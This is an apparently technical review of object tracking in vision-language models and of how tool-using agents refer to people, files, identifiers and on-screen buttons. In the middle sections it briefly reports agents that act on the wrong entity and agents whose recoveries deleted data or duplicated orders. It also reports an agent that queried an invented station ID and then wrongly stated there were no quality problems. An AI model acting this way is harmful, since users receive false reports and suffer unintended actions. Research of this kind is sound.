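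The swaps can still be combined in pairs: swaps 1 and 2 are combined at the same time as swaps 3 and 4, and so on. The results are then combined in pairs again, until only one remains. Sixteen swaps take four rounds, and a thousand take ten. Roughly, the class NC¹ contains the problems that simple logic circuits can solve this way, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The first half of the proof shows that tracking a fixed number of objects is in NC¹. Because the videos follow the spacing rule, only one rearrangement fits each pair of neighbouring frames.

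The second half shows that tracking five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. David Barrington proved in 1989 that working out the result of a long series of rearrangements of five items is that hard. Liu and Lee turn any such series into a video. Five objects stand in a row, and when two neighbours swap, one passes above the row and the other below it, so they never come close together. Tracking the objects therefore also solves the rearrangement problem. Because tracking is in NC¹ and is as hard as anything in it, it is called NC¹-complete.

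A transformer, by contrast, has the same number of layers however long the video is. Earlier work showed that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which allows a fixed number of rounds but more powerful operations in each. Theorists widely believe that TC⁰ does not contain the hardest problems in NC¹. If they are right, every such transformer must fail on some long enough videos of five identical objects.

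The proof does not explain the failures on VET-Bench. For fewer than five objects, a method with a fixed number of rounds may exist, and one certainly exists for two cups. The proof also covers videos of any length, while VET-Bench games have five swaps, and models already had trouble with one. The limit does not apply to a model that writes down the ball's position after every swap, because each word it writes gives it another pass through its layers. And if the objects look different, the model can find the right one in the last frame.

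### How depth limits a trained model

The lack of suitable training may explain more. Liu and Lee trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup videos labelled only with the correct final answers. After 60 passes through the videos, its answers were still no better than guesses. They compare this to the known difficulty of teaching networks to tell odd from even counts, where no single part of the input hints at the answer.

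In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to give the ball's position after every two frames. The model then scored 100% on VET-Bench, answering in one word without written reasoning. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore solve a five-swap game if its training covers the intermediate steps.

But the trained model scored only 37% on cup videos with 16 swaps. It scored 38% on shell games with 50 swaps, each shown as a separate image, although its training had included shell games of up to 30 swaps. To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained probes to read the ball's position from each layer. The first layer from which they could read it moved about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps. The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps the probes could not read the position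 from any layer. The proof does not require more layers for more swaps when there are three cups, but the method that the model learned apparently does.

Ye and colleagues then changed the network so that each attention layer could use its own output from earlier frames. A layer can then update the ball's position without passing it to a deeper layer. With this change, called RecurrentVLM, the model scored 91% on the 16-swap videos and 99% on the 50-swap shell games. To test whether the model uses this memory, they copied it from one game into another halfway through. In 98% of cases, the later answers fitted the game the memory came from.

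RecurrentVLM's memory stores a place, the ball's current position, and follows the ball only because the network updates that position after every swap. A code for a place can thus do the same job as an index that stays attached to an object, provided that something keeps the code up to date. The drawback is that new states overwrite old ones. After further training on the Perception Test, RecurrentVLM was 7.7 points worse than the unmodified model on questions about the order of events, and 1.8 points worse overall.

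### Writing the path down

A model can also record the ball's position in the text it writes. Molmo2, a later member of the Molmo family, can write an object's path as a list of times and coordinates, with one entry every half second. But when someone asks it where the queen ends up, it gives only a short answer such as "Left" and does no better than guessing.

Liu and Lee trained Molmo2 to write the path first and then answer. The training used 300 text examples with invented paths and no video, and it took three minutes on one processor. It corrected only the final answer, so Molmo2 learned to read the answer from the last coordinates and kept its existing ability to track. The resulting model, Molmo2-SGCoT, scored 92% on the cups and 90% on the cards. When it failed, the path typically jumped from one look-alike to another, an error known as an identity switch.

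Leading models can also solve these games if they reason in writing before answering. Ye and colleagues' results from November 2026 include GPT-6 Sol with and without such reasoning:

| Model | How it answers | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shell images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | directly | 30% | 26% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol | after reasoning | 84% | 92% | 78% | 97% |
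| Claude Opus 5.5 | after reasoning | 96% | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Molmo2-SGCoT | after writing the path | 92% | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on positions | directly | 100% | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM | directly | 100% | 100% | 91% | 99% |

Claude Opus 5.5's failure on the longer games is too large to be a gradual build-up of mistakes. Suppose that it keeps hold of the ball through each swap with probability *q*, and guesses once it has lost it. Its accuracy after *n* swaps is then

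1/3 + (2/3)·*q*ⁿ.

The model's 96% on five swaps gives *q*⁵ = 0.94, which predicts about 88% after 16 swaps, but it scored 34%. For the shell images, its 97.6% on ten swaps predicts about 89% on 50, but it scored 40%. The way the model handles a game must therefore change as the game gets longer.

### Real cups and the mirror control

Synthetic videos have no hands blocking the view. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Molmo2-SGCoT fell back to 32.7% on the 107 real clips that Liu and Lee had selected. Some of this drop may not come from losing track of the cup. The correct answers count positions from the left as seen by the person moving the cups, who faces the camera in 73 of the 107 clips. A model that followed the cup perfectly but answered from the camera's viewpoint would often confuse left and right.

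In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that two of OpenAI's models do much better. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the VET-Bench cups, 96% on the cards and 68.2% on the real clips. GPT-6.1 scored 100% on both VET-Bench tasks and 92.5% on the real clips. On the 65 harder clips, which have three cups and at least one swap, it scored 90.8%. It used an average of 125 reasoning tokens per real clip, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5. Open models from eight families, including a model with 397 billion parameters, scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench.

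The videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so the model might have learned the answers. To check, Yang and colleagues flipped the real clips left to right and changed the correct answers to match, which was possible for 103 clips. GPT-6.1 scored 91.3% on the flipped versions and 92.2% on the originals. Flipping changed the correct answer for 56 of the clips, and the model gave the old answer for only four of them.

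This makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a visual cue such as a scratch on one cup, which would also appear in the flipped clip. Yang and colleagues also generated 56 new, unreleased card videos in which the face-down cards look identical, and GPT-6.1 got all of them right. This suggests that GPT-6.1 can follow an object by its motion alone, at least over a handful of swaps. Ye and colleagues did not include it when they tested models on longer games.

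### Letting a tracker carry the identity

For models that can't do this, Yang and colleagues built Track, Then Bind, a method that needs no training. A VLM recognises the ball or the queen, and SAM 2.1 does the tracking.

In one real clip, a lime lies under the middle of three mugs. The VLM first uses the question to identify the relevant objects, here the lime and the mugs. It draws boxes around them in a few frames, and SAM 2.1 numbers each mug and tracks it through the video. The method then looks for the evidence moment, when a viewer can still tell which mug or card is the right one. For the lime, this is when the mug covers it, and for the queen, it is any moment while the card is face up.

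The VLM sees a short clip of that moment with the numbers drawn on the mugs, and is asked which mug the lime is under just after someone hides it. It answers "2". From then on, the system uses only mug 2's track to follow where the lime is. At the end, a program writes that the lime is under mug 2 and where that mug now stands, and the VLM answers the original question from this text without seeing the video again. If the system finds no clear evidence moment, as in most of the real clips, the VLM gets the whole numbered video but must still answer the same question about the moment of hiding.

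With Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, the method scored 100% on both VET-Bench tasks. On the real clips, it raised the 8-billion-parameter version from 33.6% to 51.4% and the 32-billion-parameter version from 35.5% to 52.3%. To see which parts matter, Yang and colleagues kept the same tracks and changed one step at a time:

| Version of the method | Cups, 8B | Cards, 8B | Real clips, 8B | Cups, 32B | Cards, 32B | Real clips, 32B |
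|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 51.4% | 100% | 100% | 52.3% |
| Numbers drawn on the video, original question asked directly | 44% | 40% | 32.7% | 78% | 100% | 40.2% |
| VLM has to say which number hides the target at the end | 28% | 36% | 38.3% | 46% | 88% | 49.5% |
| VLM sees the video again when it answers | 38% | 72% | 46.7% | 76% | 96% | 48.6% |
| Whole video instead of a short clip | 100% | 100% | 53.3% | 72% | 100% | 54.2% |

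The timing of the question matters a lot. The smaller model fell from 100% to near chance when it had to say where the target was at the end, although the numbers stayed on the right objects throughout. It also did badly when given both the video and the correct facts in writing, because its answers then tended to follow its own reading of the video. The short clip mattered only for the larger model on the synthetic cups.

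Access to a tracker is not enough. SpatialClaw, an agent that writes its own programs and can call the tracker SAM 3, scored 28% on the cup games and 36% on the card games when using the 32-billion-parameter model. It followed objects through the video in only about a quarter of these games. In one card game, it lost the queen when the card turned over and then guessed the middle card.

Track, Then Bind with the smaller model still got 52 of the 107 real clips wrong. Seven of these errors came from a mistake about which way the person was facing, and 38 from binding or tracking. Yang and colleagues looked through those 38 and found that the chosen track never moved to another cup. Either the VLM had chosen the wrong number, or the tracker had lost one of the other cups. In one clip, the method correctly followed the cup that hid a cube, but the tracker lost the middle cup when the person's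 hands crossed, so the method miscounted from the left and gave the wrong position for the cup it had followed.

On the real clips, the method lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, GPT-5.5 from 68.2% to 61.7% and GPT-6.1 from 92.5% to 71.0%. Of GPT-6.1's 31 errors with the method, 26 came from binding or tracking and three from the viewpoint. The method prevents a model from following the shuffle itself, which helps if the model does so unreliably but lowers accuracy if it would do so better than the tracker.

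### Perceiving, associating or updating?

A model tracking a ball hidden under one of several cups can lose it by failing to see two cups change places, by confusing one cup with another, or by seeing everything correctly but not updating its record of where the ball is. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, tried to find out which of these happens. Their benchmark, VSTAT, has 1,500 questions about 834 clips, and no question can be answered from a single frame. Some ask where an object ends up, and others ask how many pages someone turns or which word someone types.

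People scored 90.5%. Gemini-3.1 Pro scored about 44%, only modestly better than always giving the most frequent answer, and no open model scored above about 35%. Venkatraman, Zhao and colleagues (*Temporal Self-Distillation*, September 2026) raised one open model's score from 34.74% to 37.44% by training it on 12 frames to match the answers it gave with 24.

When Yu and colleagues replaced the videos in three simple computer-generated tasks with written descriptions of every event, leading models answered perfectly. Their scores on the videos dropped to about chance once a video was longer than ten seconds. Slowing five-second videos down so that every event was visible to Gemini-3.1 Pro raised its score only from 51.4% to 53.6%, which suggests that missing frames were not the main cause.

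They also compared Gemini-3.1 Pro's written reasoning with the videos. More than half of its failures began with an event it described wrongly, such as reporting a swap between the wrong two cups. In a volleyball clip, it reported each touch of the ball but gave the same player a new shirt number every time. Less often, it described the event correctly but failed to update the object's position. In one shell game, it correctly placed the target in the centre and reported that the centre and right cups were swapped, but then left the target in the centre. A model's written reasoning may not match what it computes internally, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

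The written descriptions spare a model from having to see the events, and they also put every event into words. *MET-Bench* partly separates these two kinds of help, because each of its shell-game images shows on its own which shells change places. In one experiment, all six models named the swaps in these images with 100% accuracy. Yet GPT-4o scored 36.6% when it had to follow the ball through ten images, even though it was told to reason step by step. When it first described each swap in words and then worked from its own text, it scored 98.2%, the same as in the text version of the game.

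*MET-Bench* concludes that the main problem is reasoning about what the models see, while Yu and colleagues conclude that it is seeing. These findings are compatible because the benchmarks present events differently. In *MET-Bench*, a single picture is enough to identify a swap, and models still fail to use that information unless they put it into words. In VSTAT, models often have to recognise an event from motion, and many fail to do so. Ye and colleagues' results for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, fit this explanation. It scored 97% on 50 swaps shown as images but only 78% on 16 swaps shown as video, so it can update a position many times and probably loses the ball mostly when it misreads the motion.

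Training a model to track an object through one kind of input does not necessarily help it do so through another. *MET-Bench* used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to follow the ball in shell games described in text. Its score on text rose from 37.6% to 92.2%, but its score on images stayed near chance. Training on images raised the image score to 90.4% but left the text score at 39.4%.

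Everyday videos pose further problems because objects disappear behind others, leave the picture and come back. For *TOC-Bench*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,323 questions about such events in 1,951 real videos. They derived the answers from object tracks made with SAM 3, and people checked them. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the video, from a single frame or with the frames in the wrong order. People scored 89.3%, while GPT-5.5 scored 47.1%.

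GPT-5.5 was right 68.9% of the time about whether an event had happened, but only 18.3% of the time about how often, below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 91.3% on whether a returning object was the same one, but those questions can't show much about whether a model tracks identity, because a model that saw only a single frame of each video scored 87% on them. The low counting score may be partly due to the test conditions, since GPT-5.5 received 32 frames of each video, about one per second, and could have missed a brief disappearance between frames.

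Yang and colleagues gave 1,845 of these questions to GPT-6.1, which had nearly solved the real shell games, and it scored only 52.5%. Almost none of the questions requires telling a target from its look-alikes, so for this benchmark Track, Then Bind just adds a written timeline of when each object was visible. The timeline raised GPT-6.1's score to 57.7%, though some of that gain may arise because tracking software of the same family produced both the timeline and the correct answers. Even with the timeline, its score was more than 30 points below the human score on the full set.

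## How do agents refer to things they know only through tool outputs?

A tracker can correct its record of the cups many times a second because a camera keeps observing them. When a user types "email Alex about the launch", an email agent can't observe Alex and has only the user's words and whatever its tools return.

To carry out the request, the agent calls a search tool with the name "Alex", and the tool returns the matching records. The agent chooses one and passes its identifier, the string or number that the directory issued for that record, to the email tool, which looks up the address and sends the message. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives a shorter example of the same process, in which a search for "jane" leads to a message to user 12345.

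The reference can go wrong at every step. The agent may choose the wrong Alex. It may write an identifier that belongs to nobody, or to someone else. An identifier that was valid when the agent looked it up may refer to something else by the time the agent uses it. Even if the software works, the record may no longer match the person, perhaps because Alex has left and the company has given the address to a new employee.

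### Right tool, wrong Alex

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, separate the choice of tool from the choice of target. They write an action as *a* = ⟨*t*, *B̂*, *x*⟩, where *t* is the tool, *B̂* is the set of entities the agent has chosen, and *x* is everything else, such as the text of the message. If *t\** is the correct tool, *ê* the chosen entity and *e\** the intended one, then

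ToolCorrect(a) = 1 if t = t\*, and 0 otherwise;

EntityCorrect(a) = 1 if ê = e\*, and 0 otherwise.

In a wrong-entity action, also called an entity binding failure, the agent uses the correct tool on the wrong entity (ToolCorrect = 1, EntityCorrect = 0). Suppose the directory lists Alex Chen from the launch team and Alex Kumar from customer success, and the user means Chen. If the agent calls the email tool with Kumar's identifier, the call is valid and uses the correct tool, so a test that checks only those two things would give it a full score.

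The agent can't compute EntityCorrect because it doesn't have access to *e\**. It has a set of candidates, C(m, S), containing every entity that could plausibly fit the mention *m* given the system state *S*. A mention is ambiguous if this set has more than one member. Here C("Alex", S) = {Chen, Kumar}, so "Alex" is ambiguous.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri put a gate between choosing an action and executing it. Each candidate gets a score s(m, e, S) between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request. The gate allows the call only if the best score is above a threshold τ and exceeds the second-best score by more than a margin δ.

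Suppose the threshold τ is 0.8 and the required margin δ is 0.2. If the agent considers only the name, Chen and Kumar might both score 0.85. Both pass the threshold, but the margin between them is zero, so the agent has to ask which Alex the user means. If it also considers the words "about the launch", Chen might score 0.9 and Kumar 0.5. The margin is now 0.4, so the agent sends the email to Chen. The threshold matters when the only candidate is a poor match. For example, an Alexandra who scores 0.6 would pass the margin test but not the threshold.

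The scores measure evidence, which can point to the wrong person. Suppose the user wants to warn Kumar, whose customers keep asking about the launch. The scores are still 0.9 and 0.5, so the gate opens, and EntityCorrect is 0. The gate stops an agent from guessing between candidates with close scores, but not from choosing a wrong candidate that scores well ahead.

### What the gate costs

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested 60 tasks in simulated email, calendar, document, customer-record and issue-tracking systems. They ran five models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, none of which used the wrong tool. Four methods required the model to act: one directly on the request, two after narrowing down the available tools, and one with a list of candidate entities. The other two, the gate and a stricter gate that also required recorded evidence for each choice,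 let the model ask a question instead of acting.

| Method | Right action | Wrong-entity action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tools filtered by relevance | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools filtered by cause and effect | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| List of candidate entities | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

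The direct method acted on the wrong entity in 78 of its 300 runs, and the error rates for each type of task imply that 65 of those 78 came from 13 of the 60 tasks. Five of the 13 had no right answer, such as a request to delete "the old launch plan" when there were several, so a method that had to act was bound to fail. The other eight depended on timing, typically on which of several launch-related calendar events the user meant, and all five models got every one of them wrong. This may mean that the wording misled the models, or that the test designers read it differently. The error rate on name collisions like the two Alexes was 20%. The overall error rate of about a quarter therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri warn against reading it as a rate for real offices.

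The gate's perfect record also needs some context. It acted correctly in 95 runs and declined to act in 205, but only 25 of those 205 were on tasks without a right answer. Compared with the direct method, it avoided 78 wrong actions and gave up 127 right ones. Suppose that a wrong action costs *w* and a question to the user costs *c*. The gate is then the better choice on these tasks if

205c < 78w,

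which means that a wrong action has to cost more than about 2.6 times as much as a question. An email to the wrong customer easily costs that much, while opening the wrong document may not. A company could therefore use the gate only for actions such as sending and deleting.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions from the gate, but they count a question as unnecessary only if the task was completely unambiguous. At least 75 of the 205 refusals were on tasks such as choosing between versions of a document or between similar customer accounts, where the direct method made no mistakes. The researchers implemented the gate by instructing the models to compare the candidates, without calibrated scores, so a better-tuned gate might produce fewer refusals.

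An agent can also look for more evidence before it asks the user. *AgenticER* (2026) proposes matching records in a series of steps, in which an agent may compare candidates, fetch related documents or ask a person until it can make a stable decision. With the two Alexes, the agent might be able to tell which one is meant from recent messages about the launch, without asking the user.

### Whose reference is it?

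Once an agent has a person's identifier, such as user 12345, it can send them a message without knowing anything else about them, including their name or job. This looks like reference without description, and it resembles Pylyshyn's visual index, which also contains no information about its object.

A visual index stays on an object because the eye keeps receiving light from it, whereas "12345" stays attached to Alex because the directory, which is outside the agent, links the two. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes factory software in which "S4" stands for the station that bonds parts together in an aerospace plant, but for the station that presses tablets when the software loads the configuration for a drug factory. A model could produce exactly the same tool call in both plants and refer to different machines, so what "S4" refers to can't depend on the model alone.

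An agent that knows Alex only through directory record 12345 borrows its reference from the system that issued the identifier, much as people can use a name they have picked up from others. The record is connected to Alex because someone who dealt with Alex created it and others have kept it up to date. A descriptivist could answer that the agent does have a description, "whatever the directory lists under 12345". This fits exactly one record, but it doesn't explain what connects the record to Alex. The agent needs no description of its own, but its reference can be no more reliable than the directory's.

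The case is different when the agent issues the identifiers. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write code to make several changes to a user's data. If the code fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and continues, and it may repeat a change that has already taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of these recoveries duplicated something, while others deleted data or made a new error, such as ordering the wrong product.

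A common safeguard is to attach an identifier to each operation so that the server can detect and ignore repeats. In a small pilot of 17 episodes with one model, this didn't detectably reduce the harm from repeats, because the model made up a new identifier for each retry. An identifier can refer to the same operation over time only if something keeps it constant across retries.

One object may also have several identifiers. In Chethan's example, a temperature sensor is TT-4201 to the process engineers, %IW64 in the controller's program and ReflowZone4 in the production records. An agent that reads all three systems treats these identifiers as three sensors unless a table records that they refer to the same one.

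Some identifiers are less opaque than 12345 appears to be. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists some that reveal the order in which a system created its records and others that contain the time of creation. Such details can affect what an agent does. In one experiment, GPT-6 Sol had to pick requests for human review and used their identifiers to choose, although the identifiers were supposed only to point to the requests. It picked none of the 989 requests whose identifiers met neither of two rules.

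### Invented and miscopied identifiers

Chethan asked an agent about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent queried the database for a station called "BOND-1", which doesn't exist, and received an empty result. It concluded that the bonding station had no problems, although it had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week.

In a test with 72 queries across six simulated industries, Qwen3-32B invented identifiers like this in 31 calls when it could enter any text. Most of these calls returned nothing, and the agent took that to mean there was no data or no problem. Only 14 of the 72 calls returned the right data. When the software restricted the model to identifiers that existed, all 72 calls did. The test covered only one model. Chethan expects that a plain list of allowed values alone would have prevented most of the errors, but a model could still choose S3 from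 the list when it should choose S4.

Coding agents make similar mistakes with files. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 tool calls that relied on false assumptions, more than 85% of them about files or about names in Python programs. A call that refers to a missing file usually produces an error message, which gives the agent a chance to recover, but the agents never retried in 30.3% of the episodes.

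An agent can also copy the right identifier incorrectly. Many systems use UUIDs, strings of 32 hexadecimal digits that are often largely random. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that random strings are hard for language models to copy because they lack the grammar and meaning that limit which word can come next in an ordinary sentence and so help correct a slip.

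A small chance of error on each token adds up over a long string. A UUID takes 24 tokens, according to a benchmark cited in tianpan.co's *The account number your LLM could not actually copy* (2026). If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it copies the whole UUID correctly with probability 0.999²⁴, or about 98%. The probability of copying 20 UUIDs without a mistake is 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 62%.

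The software company Dexter, in *Why We Replace UUIDs With Short IDs Before Sending Data to LLMs* (2026), reports that models in its own product swapped two characters in an identifier, confused two identifiers or invented one. Dexter replaces each UUID with a short ID before the model sees it. BoundaryML, which makes tools for developers, describes replacing UUIDs with whole numbers and then converting the numbers in the model's answers back to UUIDs. Anthropic reports that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or just with numbers counting up from 0, makes Claude more accurate in retrieval tasks.

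Replacing long identifiers with short numbers makes errors rarer but harder to detect. A UUID with one wrong digit almost certainly matches no record, so the call fails. If a prompt numbers its records from 0 to 19 and the model writes 4 instead of 3, the call succeeds on the wrong record. A short number is also valid only as long as its conversion table, so "3" may refer to a different person if the next conversation renumbers the records.

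### Pointing at a button

Agents that operate a screen face the same problem with buttons and icons. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 open-source programs of this kind. Of these, 58% relied on screenshots alone, 15% on a text version of the interface alone, and the rest used both.

An agent working from a screenshot usually refers to a button by its pixel coordinates. ScreenSpot-Pro is a widely used test of this ability. According to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), it has 1,581 examples from 23 professional applications. The model receives a screenshot and a short instruction. Its answer is correct if the click falls inside the target's box (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). The screens measure up to 5,120 by 2,880 pixels. On the largest, an icon 30 pixels square covers about 0.006% of the image.

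Scores have risen quickly. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) reports 0.8% for GPT-4o (2024) and 72.7% for Gemini 3 Pro (2025). By October 2026, a comparison in *MHVF* (2026) listed 87.9% for a method that uses GPT-5.5 and zooms in on a chosen region of the screen, and 80.1% for an open model with 8 billion parameters. Icons without text remain harder. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) raised one open model's accuracy on icons from 14.1% to 40.6% in engineering design programs and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office programs.

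A click can also miss because parts of the software handle coordinates inconsistently. Shao and colleagues found a program that always reported a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, whatever the real size. On a screen twice as wide, a click meant for the middle would land a quarter of the way across. In another program, one part rounded halves up and another rounded them to the nearest even number, so 2.5 became 3 in one and 2 in the other.

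Numbered marks, as in Set-of-Mark, let an agent choose an element from a list instead of giving coordinates. Shao and colleagues describe a phone agent that tried to tap element 70 on a screen with only 66 elements. This caused an error, but if the agent had wrongly chosen element 65, it would have tapped a real element.

An agent doesn't need coordinates if it has a text version of the page. According to its *Snapshots* documentation, the browser automation tool Playwright returns a list of everything on the page, with a reference such as e5 for each item. In the documentation's to-do list, two checkboxes have the same label, "Toggle Todo", but different references, e10 and e14, so the agent can specify which one to click. The agent can also use a selector, which is a description such as "the button named Submit", but Playwright recommends references because they point to the exact element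 the model has just seen. Charts and drawing programs may have little useful text structure, so the agent still needs a screenshot for those.

### When the page changes before the click

ScreenSpot-Pro uses still images, but real pages can change while a model is working out where to click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define this problem precisely. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. The agent looks at the page in state *s_c* and acts on it in state *s_u*. The reference has failed if

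s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Suppose the agent decides to click the point where it sees "Continue Reading", but before it clicks, a pop-up puts "Subscribe Now" in the same place. The same action now refers to a different button.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one type of change. When the layout changed, agents that clicked at coordinates hit whatever had moved into that spot. Agents that named the element itself usually still reached it, or got an error if it was gone. One agent, Midscene, read the page's structure but clicked at coordinates, and it failed in the same way as agents that used only screenshots. Whether an agent reached the right element after a layout change therefore depended on how its action named the target.

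A numbered mark probably fails when the page changes, as a coordinate does, because the software converts the number into a position from the old screenshot. If the software redraws the marks on the new page, the same number may also end up on a different button. Playwright guarantees that a reference is unique only within one snapshot and valid only until the page changes. If the reference is out of date, the tool returns an error with a suggestion to take a new snapshot. A selector picks out whatever currently fits its description, so it doesn't expire, but it may pick out a new button with the old name.

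None of these methods helps if the element stays the same but the effect of clicking it changes. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks. The button is still the right one, but clicking it now buys a ticket above the user's limit.

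The same problem occurs in file systems. A program may check that a file is safe and then open it by name, but an attacker can put another file under that name between the two steps. The usual fix is to connect to the file once and use that connection from then on. A web page can't be kept from changing in this way, so Jiang and colleagues record every relevant change while the model is deciding and check the record immediately before the action. If anything has changed, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the risky period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. However, the procedure as described stops for any recorded change, including changes to text, so a page with a running counter might block every click.

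Another approach is to keep the decision and update the target. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had Qwen3.8-27B click on a balloon that moved while the model was computing its answer. They compared three responses, with 100 trials each:

| What the balloon does | Successes with the original click | Successes after running the model again | Successes after updating only the position |
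|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Drifts at 8 pixels per second among other balloons, with the target named | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Running the model again can turn a success into a failure because it more than doubles the delay. If one answer takes about five seconds, a balloon drifting at 2 pixels per second moves about 10 pixels, and the click still lands on it. After a second run, the balloon has moved more than 20 pixels, and the click misses. A rerun helps only if the balloon has stopped. Updating the position instead typically takes about a thousandth of a second.

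The updates worked so well partly because Chen and Wang wrote a separate update procedure for each task. A general procedure would have to track the object into a newer image, which again risks an identity switch. Updating the position also can't help if the decision is out of date. In another task, a trading signal reversed while the model was computing, so the agent had to choose a different action, not just a different place to click.

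Chen and Wang also distinguish four failures that a single measure of delay would combine. An agent may never see a change, or it may ignore a newer screenshot it has already received. Its action may be right when the agent commits to it but wrong by the time it arrives, or the action may arrive after the opportunity has passed. An updated position fixes only the use of an old screenshot. If a notification disappears before the click arrives, only a faster agent would help.

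Shao and colleagues confirmed 335 failures in the 40 programs they studied, and 119 of them produced wrong behaviour without stopping the program. In one of those 119, an agent typed a WhatsApp message and clicked where it saw the send button. The message wasn't sent because the click landed on the agent's own transparent status window, which covered the button.

### Passing results by handle

Agents also have to refer to the results of earlier tool calls. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) distinguishes two ways of giving a model access to data. Pass-by-copy writes all the data into the prompt, so the prompt grows with the data. Pass-by-reference gives the model a handle a few digits long, and the data stay where they are until the model requests part of them.

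*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) wraps each existing tool in code that handles large results. If a result is too large for the prompt, the wrapper stores it in memory and returns a pointer. When the model passes that pointer to another tool, the wrapper retrieves the data before the tool runs, so the model can move the result between tools without reading or copying it. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which agents work on objects in a running program.

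Handles prevent copying errors in the data, but the agent still has to choose the right handle. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents multiple-choice questions that they could answer by running a chemistry simulator. The simulator wrote a report and, if the agent requested it, a second file with the same result to more decimal places. When the agents received an index to the report instead of its full text, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42 to 60% of runs and mostly read the second file they had requested.

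In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent should have rounded this number but cut off the last digits, and chose the option 2.750. To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues continued the same GPT-5.2 runs both with the report in the prompt and with the index. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the index. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models showed no detectable net loss.

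An instruction to round correctly didn't help, but one that named the report as the file to trust did. GPT-5.2 then always opened the report, and its accuracy returned to about what it was with the report in the prompt. Both handles led to files with the right value, but without that instruction the agent had no guidance about which file to use for its answer.

A handle and a copy also behave differently when the data change. If Alex's address changes after the search, an email sent by identifier goes to the new address, while an email sent to a copied address goes to the old one. The ticket's identifier leads to the same ticket at its new price, so the agent needs a copy of the old price to notice that the price has risen above $600. An agent therefore often needs the identifier to reach the right thing and a copied description to check, just before acting, that the thing is still as the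 user expects.

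## When is a learned state about the object and not about the signal?

Suppose a number inside a tracking program goes up whenever a cup is in view. It also goes up whenever light from a cup reaches the lens, the camera records a cup-shaped patch of pixels, or the detector outputs "cup". These nearly always happen together, so the number's behaviour is equally consistent with it standing for the cup, the light, the pixels or the detector's output. An engineer will say that it stands for the cup, and in the shell game it needs to, because the ball is under a physical cup.

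Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" so loosely that they rarely have to choose whether the tracker's number represents the cup, the light or the pixels. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the philosopher Ramsey's complaint that this usage counts practically any causal step between a network's input and its output as a representation. By that standard, the number represents all three.

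### Why correlation does not choose

A natural proposal is that a state is about whatever it correlates with best. This picks the wrong thing. Write the chain from the cup to the internal state as

C → L → P → D → R,

for the cup, the light, the pixels, the detector's output and the state. If each stage depends only on the one before it, a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

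I(R; C) ≤ I(R; L) ≤ I(R; P) ≤ I(R; D),

where I(R; X) is the amount of information that R carries about X. Each step can lose information about the cup but can't add any. Suppose the detector is right about whether there is a cup in 95% of frames, and R matches the detector in 99%, with independent errors. R then matches the cup in 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 94.1% of frames. The best-correlation rule would conclude that R is about the detector.

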